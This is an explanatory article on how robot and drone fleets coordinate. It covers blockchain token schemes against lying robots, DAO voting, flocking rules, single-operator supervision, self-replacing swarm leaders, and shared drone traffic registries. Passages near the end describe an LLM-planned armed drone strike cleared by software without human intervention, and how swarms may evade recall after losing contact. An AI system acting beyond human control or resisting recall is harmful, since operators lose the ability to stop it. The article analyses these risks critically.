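The robots also need a rule for who adds the next block. Bitcoin makes computers race to solve a puzzle, which takes too much energy for a small robot. The Brussels swarm used "proof of authority", in which robots on a fixed list take turns signing blocks at least 15 seconds apart. If a robot is unreachable on its turn, another may sign instead. In a swarm of 24, a robot that has signed must wait for 12 others to sign before signing again, so any 13 consecutive blocks have 13 different signers, a majority of the swarm.

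Sometimes two groups of robots build different versions of the ledger. When the groups meet, all the robots adopt the version with the higher score. Each block adds two points to the score if its signer was next in turn and one point otherwise. The robots accepted connections only from others within about 10 centimetres, so blocks spread as the robots passed one another.

### Paying to submit an estimate

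The smart contract requires deposits, as in the group's later training experiment, but with different rules:

1. Every robot can claim 20 free tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, at ever longer intervals.
2. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
3. The contract collects as many estimates as there are robots. It accepts the whole first batch and averages it.
4. In later batches, it rejects any estimate too far from the current average and uses the rest to update that average.
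5. Robots whose estimates it accepts get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens that the others lost.
6. The swarm has its answer after at least three batches, once the average moves by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Suppose six of 24 robots always report 0 percent and the other 18 correctly report 25 percent. The first average is 18 × 25 ÷ 24 = 18.75 percent. If the contract allows a difference of 10 percentage points, it rejects the six zeros in the second batch and accepts the correct estimates, which are 6.25 points away. The six robots lose 240 tokens in total, and each of the other 18 receives 40 + 240 ÷ 18, or about 53 tokens.

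From then on, the six robots depend on the free tokens. At one block every 15 seconds, ten hours would produce 2,400 blocks and 12 payments of free tokens, enough for six estimates per robot.

The 2023 paper gives the limit as 20 points, but *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco's doctoral thesis, which covers the same experiments, gives it as 10. The correct figure is almost certainly 10, because a limit of 20 would have let the zeros through in this example.

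By the same arithmetic, if more than 40 percent of the robots report zero, the first average falls below 15 percent and the contract rejects the honest estimates. This fits well with an earlier test on ten real robots, in which Pacheco reports that errors rose sharply once the share of Byzantine robots passed 40 percent.

### Results with real and simulated robots

The physical robots were Pi-pucks, small wheeled machines that each carry a cheap computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Strobel and colleagues ran each setting five times with up to 24 real robots and 20 times in simulation. They compared the results with a plain average that rejected nothing:

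| Robots | Byzantine share | Median error with tokens | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | None | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 8, 16 or 24 | 25% | Under 2.1 points | Over 6.5 points |
| 24 | 37.5% | Under 2.2 points | About 9.4 points (calculated) |

The tokens therefore barely reduced accuracy when every robot was honest, and they removed most of the error when some were not. Results were similar in simulations with new floor patterns, and with Byzantine robots that reported random figures. But the swarm was slower with more Byzantine robots, because the contract received fewer good estimates.

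In larger simulations, a quarter of the robots were Byzantine and the arena grew with the swarm. The median error stayed below 3 points for up to 120 robots, and a swarm of 120 took less than twice as long to agree as a swarm of eight.

Nine Byzantine robots out of 24 is more than the 3f + 1 bound allows, but the result doesn't contradict the bound because these robots lied about the floor and otherwise followed the ledger's rules. Robots that withheld blocks or sent conflicting ones to different neighbours would have been a much harder test.

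The robots could handle the extra computing even with such cheap hardware. In an hour-long trial with eight real robots, average processor use rose from 5 to 31 percent, and memory use reached about 40 percent, compared with 25 percent without the blockchain. In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, the ledger grew to 73.6 megabytes. Each robot sent about 2 kilobytes per second on average, and the traffic used less than 1 percent of the Wi-Fi capacity.

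The token system put honest robots at a disadvantage if their early estimates were poor. In one simulated run, two honest robots submitted estimates after only a few floor readings, and the contract rejected them as too far off. Both robots then earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots, so they had less influence on the result.

### From a blacklist to tokens

*Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) describes the group's first version, in which 20 simulated robots decided whether a floor had more white or black tiles. Up to nine of them always voted for black, although 66 percent of the tiles were white.

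A smart contract regularly updated each robot's opinion based on other robots' votes and recorded the result. If a robot then voted for the other colour, the contract blacklisted it for the rest of the run. The contract never blacklisted an honest robot. With two of the three voting methods tested, the swarm still usually chose white with almost any number of Byzantine robots, whereas the same methods without a blockchain failed with just a few.

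The third method let a robot keep its opinion if it claimed to have better evidence than its neighbour. The Byzantine robots claimed perfect evidence for black, so the contract never required them to switch and never detected a violation. The blacklist could detect only violations of the voting rules, so it missed robots that followed the rules but lied about the floor. The later token system compares robots' reports, so it can detect a crude lie even from a robot that obeys every rule.

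The 2018 design also relied on the same kind of puzzle as Bitcoin and produced far more data. Its ledger grew by about 10 megabytes in 15 minutes with 20 robots. The 2023 ledger grew more slowly, by about 7 megabytes an hour with 120 robots, partly because robots had to pay for each message.

### When robots rarely meet

Eight robots in the full-size arena spent most of their time out of contact with one another. They still reached an answer, but Pacheco reports that new blocks came about 30 seconds apart instead of 15.

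In larger swarms, the problem was that blocks spread too slowly. In the biggest simulations, a block took 40 to 60 seconds on average to reach other robots, while a new one was due every 15 seconds. Robots that had not yet received the latest block signed their own, and the swarm later discarded most of these duplicates. With more than 48 robots, fewer than one block in five ended up in the final ledger. A robot can put the entries from a discarded block in a later one, but the duplicates still waste computing power and radio time.

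A longer interval between blocks would reduce the waste but also delay every decision. Pacheco therefore recommends blockchains for high-level decisions and security, not for steering individual robots. Blockchains would be a poor way to send an emergency stop, because a delivery robot at walking pace covers roughly 55 to 85 metres in 40 to 60 seconds.

The ledger can stop entirely if the swarm splits into groups that cannot communicate. If 24 robots split into groups of 16 and eight, the larger group has enough signers to continue, but the smaller one can add at most eight blocks before all its members are waiting for another robot to sign. If they split into two groups of 12, both groups eventually stop. The rule prevents a small group from rewriting the ledger, but it also leaves that group unable to record decisions while it is cut off.

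Pacheco describes other weaknesses that the 2023 tests did not cover. Byzantine robots could submit their estimates at the same time and make up most of one batch, especially if the next robot to sign has had little contact with honest ones. Honest robots can also break down, which raises the Byzantine share. If six of 24 robots are Byzantine and nine honest ones stop working, that share rises from 25 to 40 percent.

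*Swarm Oracle* proposes a stricter system, which Pacheco tested on 12 real robots that had to agree on the colour of an object. Each robot stakes a fixed fraction of its tokens on its report, and the swarm decides only when the stakes reach two thirds of what all the robots together could stake. Attackers with less than a third of the tokens can't block a decision by staying silent, because the honest robots can reach two thirds without them. They also can't force a false decision, because they would have less than half of the stakes. The swarm reached correct answers even when up to a third of the robots colluded. The system also gives new tokens to robots that take part in correct decisions, so faulty robots gradually lose influence.

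### Lies that stay within the limit

Anyone, including an attacker, can read a smart contract's rules. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots that always reported estimates about 9 points below the current average, just inside the 2023 limit of 10. The contract accepted their estimates and returned their tokens.

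A minority can do only limited damage in this way. If a quarter of the robots lie like this and the rest report 25 percent, the liars end up reporting 13 percent and the average settles at 22 percent, since (3 × 25 + 13) ÷ 4 = 22. If half of them lie, the average settles at 16 percent. If slightly more than half lie, it falls below 15 percent, and the contract starts to reject the honest robots.

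Robots that send false reports can become a majority if any robot is free to join, as might happen in a fleet with several owners. The 2023 filter also depends heavily on which robots join first. Zakir and colleagues started a swarm of eight with four robots that always reported zero, then added only honest ones. The average was already so low that the contract kept rejecting the new robots' correct estimates.

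Alternatively, robots can vote to expel one another. Roughly every eight minutes, each robot submits a list of suspects, and the contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. Each robot can use its own private method to pick suspects, so an attacker doesn't know exactly what to avoid. New robots must submit a certain number of valid estimates before they can vote.

A longer probation protected the swarm much better. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly added Byzantine robots to a healthy swarm of 12, including two more for every robot that the swarm expelled. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, the Byzantine robots voted out honest ones and took over the swarm. With a probation of ten estimates, the Byzantine share still reached as much as 80 percent, but it fell below a third after the researchers stopped adding them. Real robots showed a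 similar pattern in a demonstration with one run per setting.

The swarm also voted out some honest robots, especially when the liars were subtle. Probation gives little protection against an attacker whose robots submit ten honest estimates before they start to lie.

### Bad data and bad orders

All these methods work best when honest robots measure the same thing, because an unusual report is then probably wrong. On a city street, however, a robot may be the only one to report a flooded underpass because no other robot has been there. Even in the laboratory, when Zakir and colleagues clustered the white tiles in two corners, honest robots' estimates varied much more, which made these robots harder to distinguish from those sending false reports.

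The swarm also could not detect a fault that all its members shared. The robots in the 2023 experiments ran the same software. If an update to the floor sensor made 23 of 24 robots report 40 percent white tiles instead of 25 percent, the contract would accept and reward their estimates, reject the one correct robot's estimate, and take that robot's tokens.

The token economy also controls very little of what a robot does, and it transfers none of the five control powers. A robot with no tokens cannot influence the estimate, but it can still drive around, block a corridor or carry out an order.

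The laboratory kept those powers. Before each run with real robots, one host computer identified which robots were switched on, then sent them all a first block containing the member list and the smart contract. It could also replace their control software. The host did not intervene during a run, so the swarm was independent for that time, but whoever operated the host could have taken control of the swarm without submitting any false reports about the tiles.

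The ledger itself would still be useful to a commercial fleet. Every robot has a signed copy of the whole history, so investigators could learn who sent which message even if they recovered only one machine.

### Letting stakeholders vote on tasks

A smart contract can count people's votes as well as average robots' estimates. A group that makes its decisions through such votes is called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. *A Framework for Collective Robot Control* (Duguleană, Duguleană and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a DAO to choose what robots do. Companies, public bodies, charities and individuals would use a web application to vote on a list of actions available to a robot. The contract would rank the actions, and a software link would send the winning one to the robot.

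Restaurants, the operator and the city might vote on which districts a delivery fleet serves on Sundays. Duguleană and colleagues suggest uses in factories, warehouses, hospitals and disaster relief, but report no experiment. *RODEO* (2026) goes further technically, with software that passes tasks and proofs between Ethereum and robots that run ROS.

An obvious objection to collective control is that it is slow. Duguleană and colleagues report that an entry becomes irreversible after an hour on Bitcoin, between 78 seconds and 15 minutes on Ethereum, and about a second on some newer blockchains. With a fast blockchain, most of the delay comes from people, who have to notice a proposal, understand it and vote. A vote on Sunday deliveries can stay open for a week, but nobody can hold one while a robot waits at a kerb. For the same reason, the paper's suggestion of collective control over surgical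 robots looks particularly unwise.

Zakir and colleagues suggest a more workable division of decisions. Committees of human stakeholders would vote on general rules, such as when the swarm must pause or what it takes to expel a robot, and the robots would make routine decisions within those rules. Their experiment covers only the robots' part, since the robots could expel one another but could not change the voting rules.

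A more serious problem is that votes can be bought. In Duguleană and colleagues' design, users with more tokens have more voting power, and they can acquire tokens by investing, so a rich company could buy control of the fleet. The robots in Brussels had to earn most of their tokens with accurate estimates. Giving each stakeholder one vote would prevent such a purchase, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a stakeholder and check that nobody had registered twice. Whoever did this would hold much of the power that the scheme was meant to spread.

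Low turnout makes it cheaper to buy enough votes to win, and Zakir and colleagues note that it is common in existing DAOs. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, but the people who usually vote hold only 100 of them. Someone who buys 101 tokens from the other holders can win every vote, even if all the usual voters object. If a vote counted only when at least 400 tokens took part, the buyer would need 300, with the usual voters' 100 making up the rest. But the usual voters could then no longer pass anything by themselves, so a harmless change to the Sunday route might fail because most token holders ignored it.

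Attackers can also hide harmful code in a proposal that looks routine, or submit so many proposals that nobody reads them all. Some financial DAOs delay a vote's effect, which gives members time to spot such tricks. A similar delay would suit changes to a fleet's rules, but an emergency stop cannot wait, so a few named people would still need the power to stop the robots without a vote.

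## Drone swarms under central, distributed and mixed command

Drones in flight can approach each other too quickly to vote on how to avoid a collision. If two drones fly towards each other, each at 8 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 16 metres every second. If each takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, they need almost 27 metres between them to avoid a crash.

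A central planner can avoid the problem by working out every path before takeoff. The largest drone light shows have flown more than 5,000 drones this way, according to *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023), but those drones do not react to one another. A central computer can also steer drones while they fly. The largest example known to Balázs and colleagues had only 20 miniature drones, in a room with cameras that tracked each one precisely. If the computer or its radio link fails, all the drones lose their guidance at once. In a distributed swarm, each drone steers itself by watching or listening to its neighbours.

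### Steering by the neighbours

Early computer models of bird flocks used only three rules: keep away from close neighbours, match the speed and direction of those a little farther off, and move towards distant ones. In *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) adapted these rules to real drones in Hungary. They kept the first two and replaced the third with virtual walls that held the flock inside a square. Each drone also had a preferred speed.

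The separation rule pushes a drone away from a neighbour at a speed of p × (R − r), where r is the distance between them, R is the range of the rule and p is its strength. If R is 20 metres, p is 0.5 per second and the neighbour is 14 metres away, the push is 0.5 × 6 = 3 metres per second. Equal pushes from opposite sides cancel out.

The alignment rule limits how much the velocities of two neighbours may differ. Drones that can brake at a metres per second squared can lose a speed difference of roughly √(2ar) within r metres. If a = 4, they can lose 8 metres per second over 8 metres, but only 4 metres per second over 2 metres. Distant drones can therefore fly almost independently, but must match velocities more closely as they approach each other.

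The drone then adds these corrections to its target velocity. Suppose the target is 6 metres per second east, the separation rule adds 3 metres per second north, and matching the neighbours' velocities requires no correction. The drone will fly at √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7 metres per second, about 27 degrees north of east. A moment later it repeats the calculation with new positions.

No drone plans for the group or gives orders to another. But the flock's behaviour depends on 11 numbers, the same on every drone, that set the strength and range of the rules. The researchers used a supercomputer to search for good values. Each search tried 15,000 combinations and tested each one in a ten-minute simulated flight. The researchers then adjusted the values by hand to keep the real drones farther apart. Anyone able to install different numbers on all the drones could change how the whole flock flies.

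### Ten drones, then 30, then 100

*Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) described ten drones that flew together outdoors without a central computer. The system worked only up to about 4 metres per second, because its rules did not properly account for how slowly a drone brakes.

By 2018, Vásárhelyi and colleagues had flown 30 drones at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second, all at the same altitude, within square areas 200 to 260 metres wide. The flights lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The average distance to a drone's nearest neighbour was 12 to 30 metres, depending on the speed and the moment, and the smallest gap between any two drones ranged from about 5 to 15 metres. None collided, even though their satellite positions could be wrong by 2 or 3 metres and their radios sometimes lost contact for about a second.

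In the 2023 experiment, 100 drones each flew to their own series of random destinations on the edge of a circle with a radius of 125 metres, so they didn't have a flock's advantage of all flying the same way. They travelled at 6 metres per second in two layers, one 14 metres above the other. If half the drones were in each layer, each drone had an area of about 31 by 31 metres to itself.

Each drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination ten times a second, and its neighbours used this information to predict where it would go. No drones collided, but some came within the 3 metres that the researchers counted as risky, and the closest pair passed 1.5 metres apart. Balázs and colleagues advise anyone repeating the experiment to use a larger safety distance.

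Avoiding one another also slowed the drones. They averaged 3.57 metres per second along the direct line to their destinations, about 60 percent of their travel speed, because they took detours, waited, and climbed or descended between layers. A simulation with the same settings predicted 3.52 metres per second, which is some reason to trust the group's simulations of larger swarms.

In those simulations with 100 drones, the rules made dangerous encounters about 2,500 times rarer than if the drones had ignored one another at the same density. With 5,000 drones, each one travelled as fast as before and had no more computing to do, but there were about 270 times as many dangerous encounters, although the swarm was only 50 times larger.

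Distributed steering still depends on communication. When Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated 100 drones flocking at 32 metres per second with a one-second message delay, the drones had three or four collisions per run on average. The collisions disappeared when the delay was shorter and the radios reached more than about 240 metres. A ground station also sent the 2023 drones corrections that made their satellite positions more accurate. They could have flown without these corrections, but would have needed more space.

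### One commander and more than 100 vehicles

An operator may want a swarm to do more than avoid collisions, for example to search a particular building. In its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested how one person could direct such work. The exercises used both drones and ground robots and took place at the US Army's urban training sites.

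Checking every vehicle individually would have been impractical. At ten seconds each, one round of 100 vehicles would take almost 17 minutes, longer than the Hungarian drones could stay in the air. The commander instead chose a "play", a prepared group task, and could make small changes to it, while the vehicles handled their own movement. Julie Adams, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, compares the commander's role to that of a quarterback in American football.

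*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) uses the exercises to study the commander's workload. Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, which had more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors that measured physical signs of strain. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions.

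This is good evidence that one trained person can supervise a large swarm during an exercise. It is less reassuring about emergencies, because a few minutes of overload could come just when someone needs to stop the swarm. Waymo's remote staff could also handle an ordinary day, and fell behind only when many cars sent requests for help at once.

A mission can also succeed while many vehicles contribute nothing. DARPA aimed to launch 250 vehicles from a small area, and *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes congestion that kept vehicles from carrying out their assignments. The launch area grew from one exercise to the next, but so did the swarm, so each vehicle did not necessarily have more room. Satellite positioning errors made the crowding worse, because vehicles had to allow for a neighbour being some distance from where it appeared to be. Adding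 vehicles can therefore reduce the share that is useful, even if the commander has attention to spare.

A second team tested its own system at five urban training ranges over four years. By the sixth field exercise, the team was asking whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

In OFFSET, each vehicle steered itself, but a single commander assigned the tasks, so anyone who took over the commander's station could have misdirected all the vehicles.

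### A leader that any robot can replace

The single station or lead drone that commands a swarm is normally its weak point. The Brussels laboratory whose robots used tokens to shut out faulty members has also designed a swarm that replaces its own leader. *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) calls this leader the "brain", a role that any robot can take.

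Every robot starts as the brain of a group of one. When two robots from different groups meet, they compare their groups' quality scores, which are random by default. The robot from the lower-scoring group becomes the other's "child" and brings along any robots below it. As groups merge, they form a tree with one brain at the top.

Child robots send what they sense up the tree, and parent robots send instructions down it. The brain only needs to communicate with the robots next to it, so its work does not grow much with the size of the swarm. A robot can also adjust an instruction to suit its surroundings. For example, if the brain is leading the swarm straight ahead, a ground robot that meets a small obstacle goes around it without waiting for a new plan.

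The tree can change during a mission. In one test, the swarm came to a wall with two openings. A robot that learned of an opening left its parent and raised its quality number according to the opening's width. The other robots regrouped around the one that had found the wider opening. That robot became the new brain and led them through. In another test, the brain sent some robots to find a missing member. The rescue team formed a separate group with its own brain and rejoined the others when it returned.

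The researchers tested four missions with small ground robots and drones. They ran each setup at least five times with eight real robots and 50 times in simulation with up to 65 robots. They also ran some trials with up to 12 real robots. All the trials succeeded. The robots used no satellite positioning or remote control, and two robots could exchange messages only if one could see the other.

In simulation, the system failed more often with larger swarms. Swarms of up to 125 robots always formed the intended tree within the time limit, but about 5 percent of trials failed with 125 to 220 robots, and about 20 percent failed with 220 to 250.

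To test recovery, the researchers remotely switched off a physical robot acting as the brain, and another robot immediately took over. Losing a ground robot did little harm because the rest stayed connected, but a failed drone could cut off some of the ground robots below it in the tree, since they relied on drones to see where they were. The robots that remained connected continued the mission without them.

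A preprint of the study, *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024), gives results for harsher tests with 65 simulated robots. Each robot, including the brain, had a one-in-three chance of failing permanently in some trials and a two-in-three chance in others. In every trial, the working robots that were not stuck reorganized themselves and carried on. When all the robots lost vision or radio links for up to 30 seconds, the swarm re-formed afterwards and left at most three robots behind.

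These tests covered robots that stopped working but not robots that sent false information. A robot accepts a new parent partly based on the quality number, so a hostile robot that always claimed the highest number could probably recruit its neighbours, then their neighbours, and end up as the brain. In the laboratory's 2018 voting experiment, hostile robots defeated one voting method in much the same way, by claiming perfect evidence. A real fleet would need some independent check on such claims.

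The robots chose who would lead, but the researchers had designed each mission's goals and possible behaviours in advance and put the same program on every robot.

### Permission to ask and permission to command

In a tree, a parent can both ask its child for something and order it to act. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, the design in which robots ask one another for work, separates the two. Suppose a delivery robot needs another robot to open a secured door. The delivery robot needs request authority to ask. The second robot needs execution authority to open the door, and its own rules determine whether it has this, so it doesn't have to comply with a valid request. Override authority determines whether the request can interrupt what the second robot is already doing, and can be set to never, mild priority, firm interruption or emergency only. Audit authority determines who must receive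 a record of the exchange.

When a robot has a problem, such as a slipping gripper, it first tries again by itself, then asks another robot for help. If that fails, the fleet looks for a robot that can take over the task, and a person steps in last. In one simulated case, the robot stopped trying by itself after two attempts or 30 seconds.

The researchers compared this design with two alternatives that they had built themselves. In the first, a central controller assigned all the work and handled every failure. In the second, each robot consisted of four software agents, for planning, acting, communicating and recovering, and these dealt directly with the agents in other robots. Each design went through five scenarios 20 times with four simulated robots:

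| Measure | Federated robots | Central controller | Four agents per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Decisions traceable to the responsible robot or person | 94% | 69% | 53% |
| Failures resolved by the robot itself or one peer | 89% | 51% | 80% |
| Time to reassign a task or pass on a failure | 3.0 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Runs that needed a person | 14% | 32% | 19% |

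The paper reports these differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large. For traceable decisions, the federated design's advantage was 2.91 over the central controller and 4.88 over the robots with four agents. For keeping failures local, its advantages were 1.44 and 0.48, respectively. The detailed results show that 4.88 is the effect on traceable decisions, although the abstract gives it as the effect on keeping failures local.

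The largest effects are weak evidence of how well the designs would work, because they follow largely from the definitions. In the paper's worked example, the log listed the central controller as the owner of seven of the ten decisions. The paper counted all seven as untraceable, on the grounds that the controller had only passed on decisions for which the robots were responsible. An investigator might reasonably find such a log clear enough. The paper describes the large values as consequences of the architecture, not as surprising findings.

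The comparison of completed tasks is more useful. With four robots, central control did just as well and reassigned work faster. With 16, the federated fleet completed 88 percent of its tasks and the centrally controlled one 81 percent, which suggests that the controller was becoming a bottleneck. The tests ran in a simulator that modelled messages and permissions but not physical movement, and no messages were lost, whereas a real fleet in a city would lose some.

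The federated design also depended on a central component, a shared directory where robots list what they can do. Without it, the completion rate fell from 95 to 46 percent, because a robot that needed a door opened could not find another that could open it. Anyone who controlled the directory could hide a robot from the others without touching it. The design allows for several directories, but the experiments did not test them at scale.

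The paper accepts that armed forces may prefer a single commander who can override the robots' local decisions. The checks that make a fleet's decisions easy to trace take time, and a robot's right to decline a request is awkward in the middle of a coordinated manoeuvre.

### When the swarm is armed

Military swarms combine distributed movement with central command, and much less is public about them. Perdix, an early American example, had 103 small fixed-wing drones. Vásárhelyi and colleagues inferred from the official video that the drones received a set of targets in advance, chose one together and then each flew to it. The researchers could not tell how the drones communicated or whether they avoided one another.

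The American start-up Scout AI has since demonstrated a system in which language models do much of the planning. In the test, according to TechSpot, an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters turned a single command into a plan and sent parts of it to smaller models, of about 10 billion parameters, on board an off-road vehicle and several drones. The smaller models sent instructions to the software that drove and flew the machines. The vehicle went to its destination and launched the drones, one of which destroyed an unoccupied test truck with an explosive charge.

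A person had approved the mission, but software gave the final clearance to detonate, and nobody intervened between the command and the explosion. Because so much depends on the first command, it should be at least as specific as a delivery robot's signed mission.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a person does not have to approve every strike. Scout AI's technology chief, Collin Otis, says the company's software works within defined rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs to experiment with such systems to stay competitive, but he warns it is hard to verify that the models behave reliably.

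One successful attack on a truck at a test site cannot settle that question. Scout AI holds four contracts with the US military and is competing for another that involves swarms, but it expects to need at least another year of development before its system is ready for use. An error would also be harder to contain in its design than in a flock, because a model that writes plans can produce one that nobody has tested. The flocking rules are a few lines of arithmetic, which a tester can check at thousands of distances and speeds.

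### Calling a swarm back

A swarm that can replace its leader can keep operating after losing it, but may also be harder to recall. If the operators of the Brussels swarm shut down its brain, the nearest robot would take over and pursue the same goals. If they instead ordered the brain to stop every robot, the order would not reach a group that had lost contact. That group would have its own brain and might still be following the old mission.

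Suppose an operator sends a recall order to 100 drones, and each has a 95 percent chance of receiving it. On average, five will miss it. The chance that all 100 receive it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Sending the order three times would raise this to almost 99 percent, but only if each attempt's chance of success were independent of the others. A drone behind a hill, or one whose radio an enemy is jamming, will probably miss all three.

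Drones can relay an operator's order to nearby drones that are out of the operator's range. In the 2023 experiment, radio reception typically began to weaken beyond about 80 metres, and the circle was 250 metres across, so an order that every drone passed on would need about four steps to cross it. At ten broadcasts a second, that would take less than half a second if no messages were lost. The drones should accept a relayed order only if the operators have signed it. Relaying cannot reach a group that is cut off from everyone else.

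A drone's behavior after losing contact therefore matters more than how well it receives orders. The Hungarian drones had an onboard fail-safe that made them fly home or land at once, depending on how serious the fault was. This is a sensible default for unarmed drones, but an army may reject it because an enemy could send a whole swarm home by jamming its radios. If the drones carry on without contact, however, the army cannot call off an attack after learning that civilians are in the area.

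A partial solution is to separate permission to fly from permission to use force. A drone that lost contact could still avoid its neighbours and fly home, but its permission to attack would lapse. An enemy could therefore still prevent attacks by jamming, which is a real military drawback. A commander who would not accept this could let the permission to attack last for, say, ten minutes after the last contact, but would then have to accept attacks based on information up to ten minutes old.

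A drone's battery also limits how long it can fly. The Hungarian drones would have come down within about 15 minutes whatever their software did, but larger aircraft can stay up for hours.

Even a recall that reaches every drone takes time, because landing space is limited. Balázs and colleagues found that adding more layers of traffic helped less than they had expected, because drones still crowded together where they arrived and departed. If a landing area can take one drone every three seconds, 100 drones need five minutes to land. With batteries that last 15 minutes, operators would have to order the recall within the first ten minutes or provide more places to land.

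## Rival drone operators sharing the sky without a central controller

Unlike the drones in a swarm, delivery drones from competing companies have different owners and run different software. In some suburbs of Dallas, they share the airspace below 400 feet, where air traffic controllers do not keep them apart. The companies coordinate through a system described in *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21, 2021), from the standards organization ASTM International.

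Each operator uses a service supplier, which checks its flight plans against other operators' plans. The delivery company Wing runs its own supplier, while the technology company ANRA serves several operators. A plan consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, that should contain the drone throughout its flight. The blocks include a margin for wind and navigation errors, so other suppliers don't need to know how accurately the drone flies.

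Suppliers find one another through a Discovery and Synchronization Service, essentially a shared registry. It stores the approximate location of each planned flight and the contact details of its supplier. The supplier keeps the flight's details, which protects the privacy of operators and customers, according to *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, InterUSS's description of an open-source version of the registry.

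### One conflict, step by step

Suppose company A plans a delivery from 12:00 to 12:10, and company B wants to fly across A's route at 12:05.

1. A's supplier asks the registry about other flights in the area and finds none. It registers A's plan, and the registry gives the plan a version number.
2. B's supplier asks about the same area. The registry returns a reference to A's flight, with contact details for A's supplier.
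3. B's supplier requests the details from A's supplier, which sends the exact blocks of airspace, their times and the version number.
4. B's supplier compares the plans and finds an overlap. If the regulator doesn't allow flights of equal priority to overlap, the one planned first keeps its place, so B moves its crossing to 12:12.
5. B's supplier submits the new plan with the version number of every flight nearby. The registry accepts the plan only if these numbers are complete and up to date.
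6. Before takeoff, each supplier checks again for conflicts and then activates its plan.

If A changes its route while B's supplier is still working on B's plan, A's plan gets a new version number. The registry then rejects B's plan because it includes A's old version number. InterUSS tests this check by submitting an overlapping plan with a version number missing. The registry has to reject the plan and list the conflicting flights so that the supplier can fetch their details and try again.

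The check also works when two suppliers plan at the same moment. The registry processes one plan first and rejects the other, because the second plan lacks the version number of the flight just registered. Without version numbers, both suppliers could see an empty sky and register overlapping flights a second apart. Nobody has to lock the airspace while planning, because the registry rejects plans based on outdated information when they are submitted.

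The standard doesn't prescribe how a supplier should find a new route. Sometimes no other route exists, and the flight cannot go ahead as planned.

### Keeping the copies of the registry consistent

The version check works only if all the suppliers use the same data. If A registered its flight with one copy of the registry, and B used another copy that had not yet received A's plan, both plans could pass the check.

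*Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024) explains NASA's understanding of how several organizations can host the registry together. Each runs at least two database computers and a service that answers suppliers' requests. All the hosts' database computers form a single database, currently CockroachDB, so a supplier gets the same answer from any host and can switch to another if one fails. The designers wanted the registry to survive failures, and they didn't want to have to "pick a winner" among the companies that might run it.

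CockroachDB stores several copies of each record and completes a change only when a majority of the copies have it. Tolerating f crashed hosts takes 2f + 1 copies on separate hosts, so one host can fail if three organizations hold one copy each, and two can fail if five do. If one organization held two of three copies, its failure alone would stop new registrations.

A host cut off from the majority by a network partition can't register flights until the connection returns. Giving up availability is the right choice, since a delayed delivery is much better than two approved plans for the same airspace.

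The majority rule does not protect against a Byzantine host. Such a host could delete a flight from the shared database, and the honest hosts would copy the deletion.

Separate registries would be harder to keep consistent. Rios compares a pair of registries that must cooperate with prisoners in different cells who play chess by calling out moves, each using their own board. The game can work, but mistakes are likely.

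Shared hosting was still only planned for the US network in September 2025, according to *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper that the US government submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, that month. The suppliers therefore apparently still depended on individual hosts.

### When the registry or a supplier is unreachable

In the standard, a "fail-safe" failure is one that may interrupt service but does not create danger. For example, if an operator's supplier is down, the operator cannot activate a plan, so the drone has to stay on the ground.

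If one host of the registry fails, suppliers switch to another. If none is available, they can't register new plans, because they can't show that they know about every flight nearby. Drones already in the air can continue through their reserved airspace, where nobody else can make new reservations. The danger is a drone that leaves its reserved airspace during the outage, since its supplier may not be able to find out whom to warn.

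A supplier's failure can also block its competitors' flights. If A's supplier is down, B's supplier can't get the details and version number of A's flight, so it can't plan a flight nearby. Butterworth-Hayes reports in *One year on* that failures at individual companies did stop new flights from being authorized across the wider US network. These failures happened while suppliers were still qualifying, and participants said the failures were very rare and quickly resolved.

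The network therefore needs a way to declare a supplier down. Other suppliers could then safely plan routes through airspace reserved for its flights that had not started, since it could not activate them, but they would still have to avoid its drones in the air. Whoever makes this declaration could misuse it to cancel a competitor's reservations. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) lists "availability arbitration", the process for settling whether a supplier is available, among the parts of the standard that still needed work.

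### What the field test found

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, tested the system with NASA and six suppliers from July 2022 to April 2023. Two teams, one in New York state and the other in Virginia and Texas, combined real and simulated flights and tried not to script the operators' decisions. In the final week, the teams flew 197 operations in New York and 147 in Virginia and Texas.

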